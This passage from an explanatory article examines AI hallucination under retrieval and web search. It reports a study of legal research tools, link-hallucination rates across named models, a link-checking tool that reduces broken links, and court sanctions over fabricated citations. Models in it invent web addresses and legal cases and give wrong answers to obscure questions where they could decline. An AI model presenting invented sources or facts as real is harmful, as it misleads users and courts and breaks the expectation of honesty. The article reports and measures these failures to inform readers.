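Web search is one form of retrieval, in which software fetches documents for a model. The system turns the user's question into a search query and places the pages or passages it finds in the model's context before the model answers, so the model no longer needs to have stored the fact. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that rare facts were much less of a problem for models given the right paragraph.

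Search helps only if it finds the right passage, however. If Wierzbnik appears only in a scanned membership list that no search engine has indexed, a search for her birthday will return pages about other Polish botanists. The model can then decline to answer, or it can invent a date from details in those pages or from memory. If the search does find the list, the model may still misread it, for example by reporting the year she joined the society as the year she was born. The misread date would be more convincing than the invented one because it would come with a link to a real document containing her name and that year.

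*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, was an early test of commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools searched legal databases before answering, and some providers had advertised this as a way to avoid hallucination. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support its claim. By this standard, the tools hallucinated in 17–33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without such a database.

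Some of the errors did not involve invented cases. One tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as still valid, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The tool had found a real earlier decision but missed the 2022 ruling. These products and the models behind them have changed since 2024, so the percentages don't measure how current versions perform.

### Links that lead nowhere

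Some of the web addresses in answers from systems that search the web have probably never existed, even though these systems could copy the addresses of the pages they found. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers to two sets of research questions. When a link did not open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not.

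The table gives the results for six of the ten systems on the first set. "Deep research" systems run many searches and write a long report, while the others answer after a single search query.

| System | Links that did not open | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
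| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

GPT-4.1 produced far fewer broken links than OpenAI's deep research system, but none of its broken links had ever worked. Most of the deep research system's had, which suggests that it took them from a slightly outdated search index. Rao and colleagues think a model like GPT-4.1 may be writing addresses that resemble real ones instead of copying what a search returned, though they could not inspect the commercial systems to check.

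Together, the two deep research systems had a higher rate of hallucinated links than the eight other systems (10.7% against 4.8%). The difference reflects Google's system more than deep research in general, because Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of the two systems' links, while OpenAI's had one of the lowest rates in the study. Google's system gave by far the most links of any system, 113 per question.

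The second set of questions came from experts in 32 fields, and three somewhat newer models answered them. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Links per question | Did not open | Broken links per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4 | 8.5% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 4.2% | 0.4 |

The subject mattered too. Only 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on mathematics were broken, compared with 17.4% on health and medicine.

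The method can err in both directions. It counts a real page as hallucinated if the archive never saved it. But the researchers left out links that blocked their software, some of which may have been broken. They also checked only whether a page opened, so a working link to an unrelated page would have passed.

Invented links are easy to remove. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line tool for checking links and let the three newer models use it while answering 435 of the questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated visits. In a sample of these, nearly nine in ten led to pages that existed.

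The model has to act on the tool's results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, ran the same checks but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still broken.

### Which questions still draw inventions

Queen and Zou repeated the 2023 prompts and found that the newest models rarely invent references when someone asks for a few sources on a broad subject. Early chatbots often gave the wrong birth date and university when asked about the life of a minor academic. The same request can now produce a short, accurate reply or a statement that the model has little information. But this depends on the model, and asking for a long, detailed biography probably increases the risk of invented details.

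Models still give many wrong answers to obscure factual questions when they work from memory and seldom abstain. Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of these questions correctly than any other model on AA-Omniscience, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it is more likely to give a wrong one than to decline. Gemini 4 Argon, also a leading model, declines nearly all the questions it doesn't have the right answer to, but it answers fewer questions.

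Specialised questions that need exact sources remain difficult, especially when each reply builds on the one before. Tools that remove dead links don't help when a cited source exists but doesn't support the claim.

Invented cases still reach the courts. Voss cites a public tracker that had counted 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting 15 non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations. As with the invented references in published papers, the total can rise even as newer models invent less.
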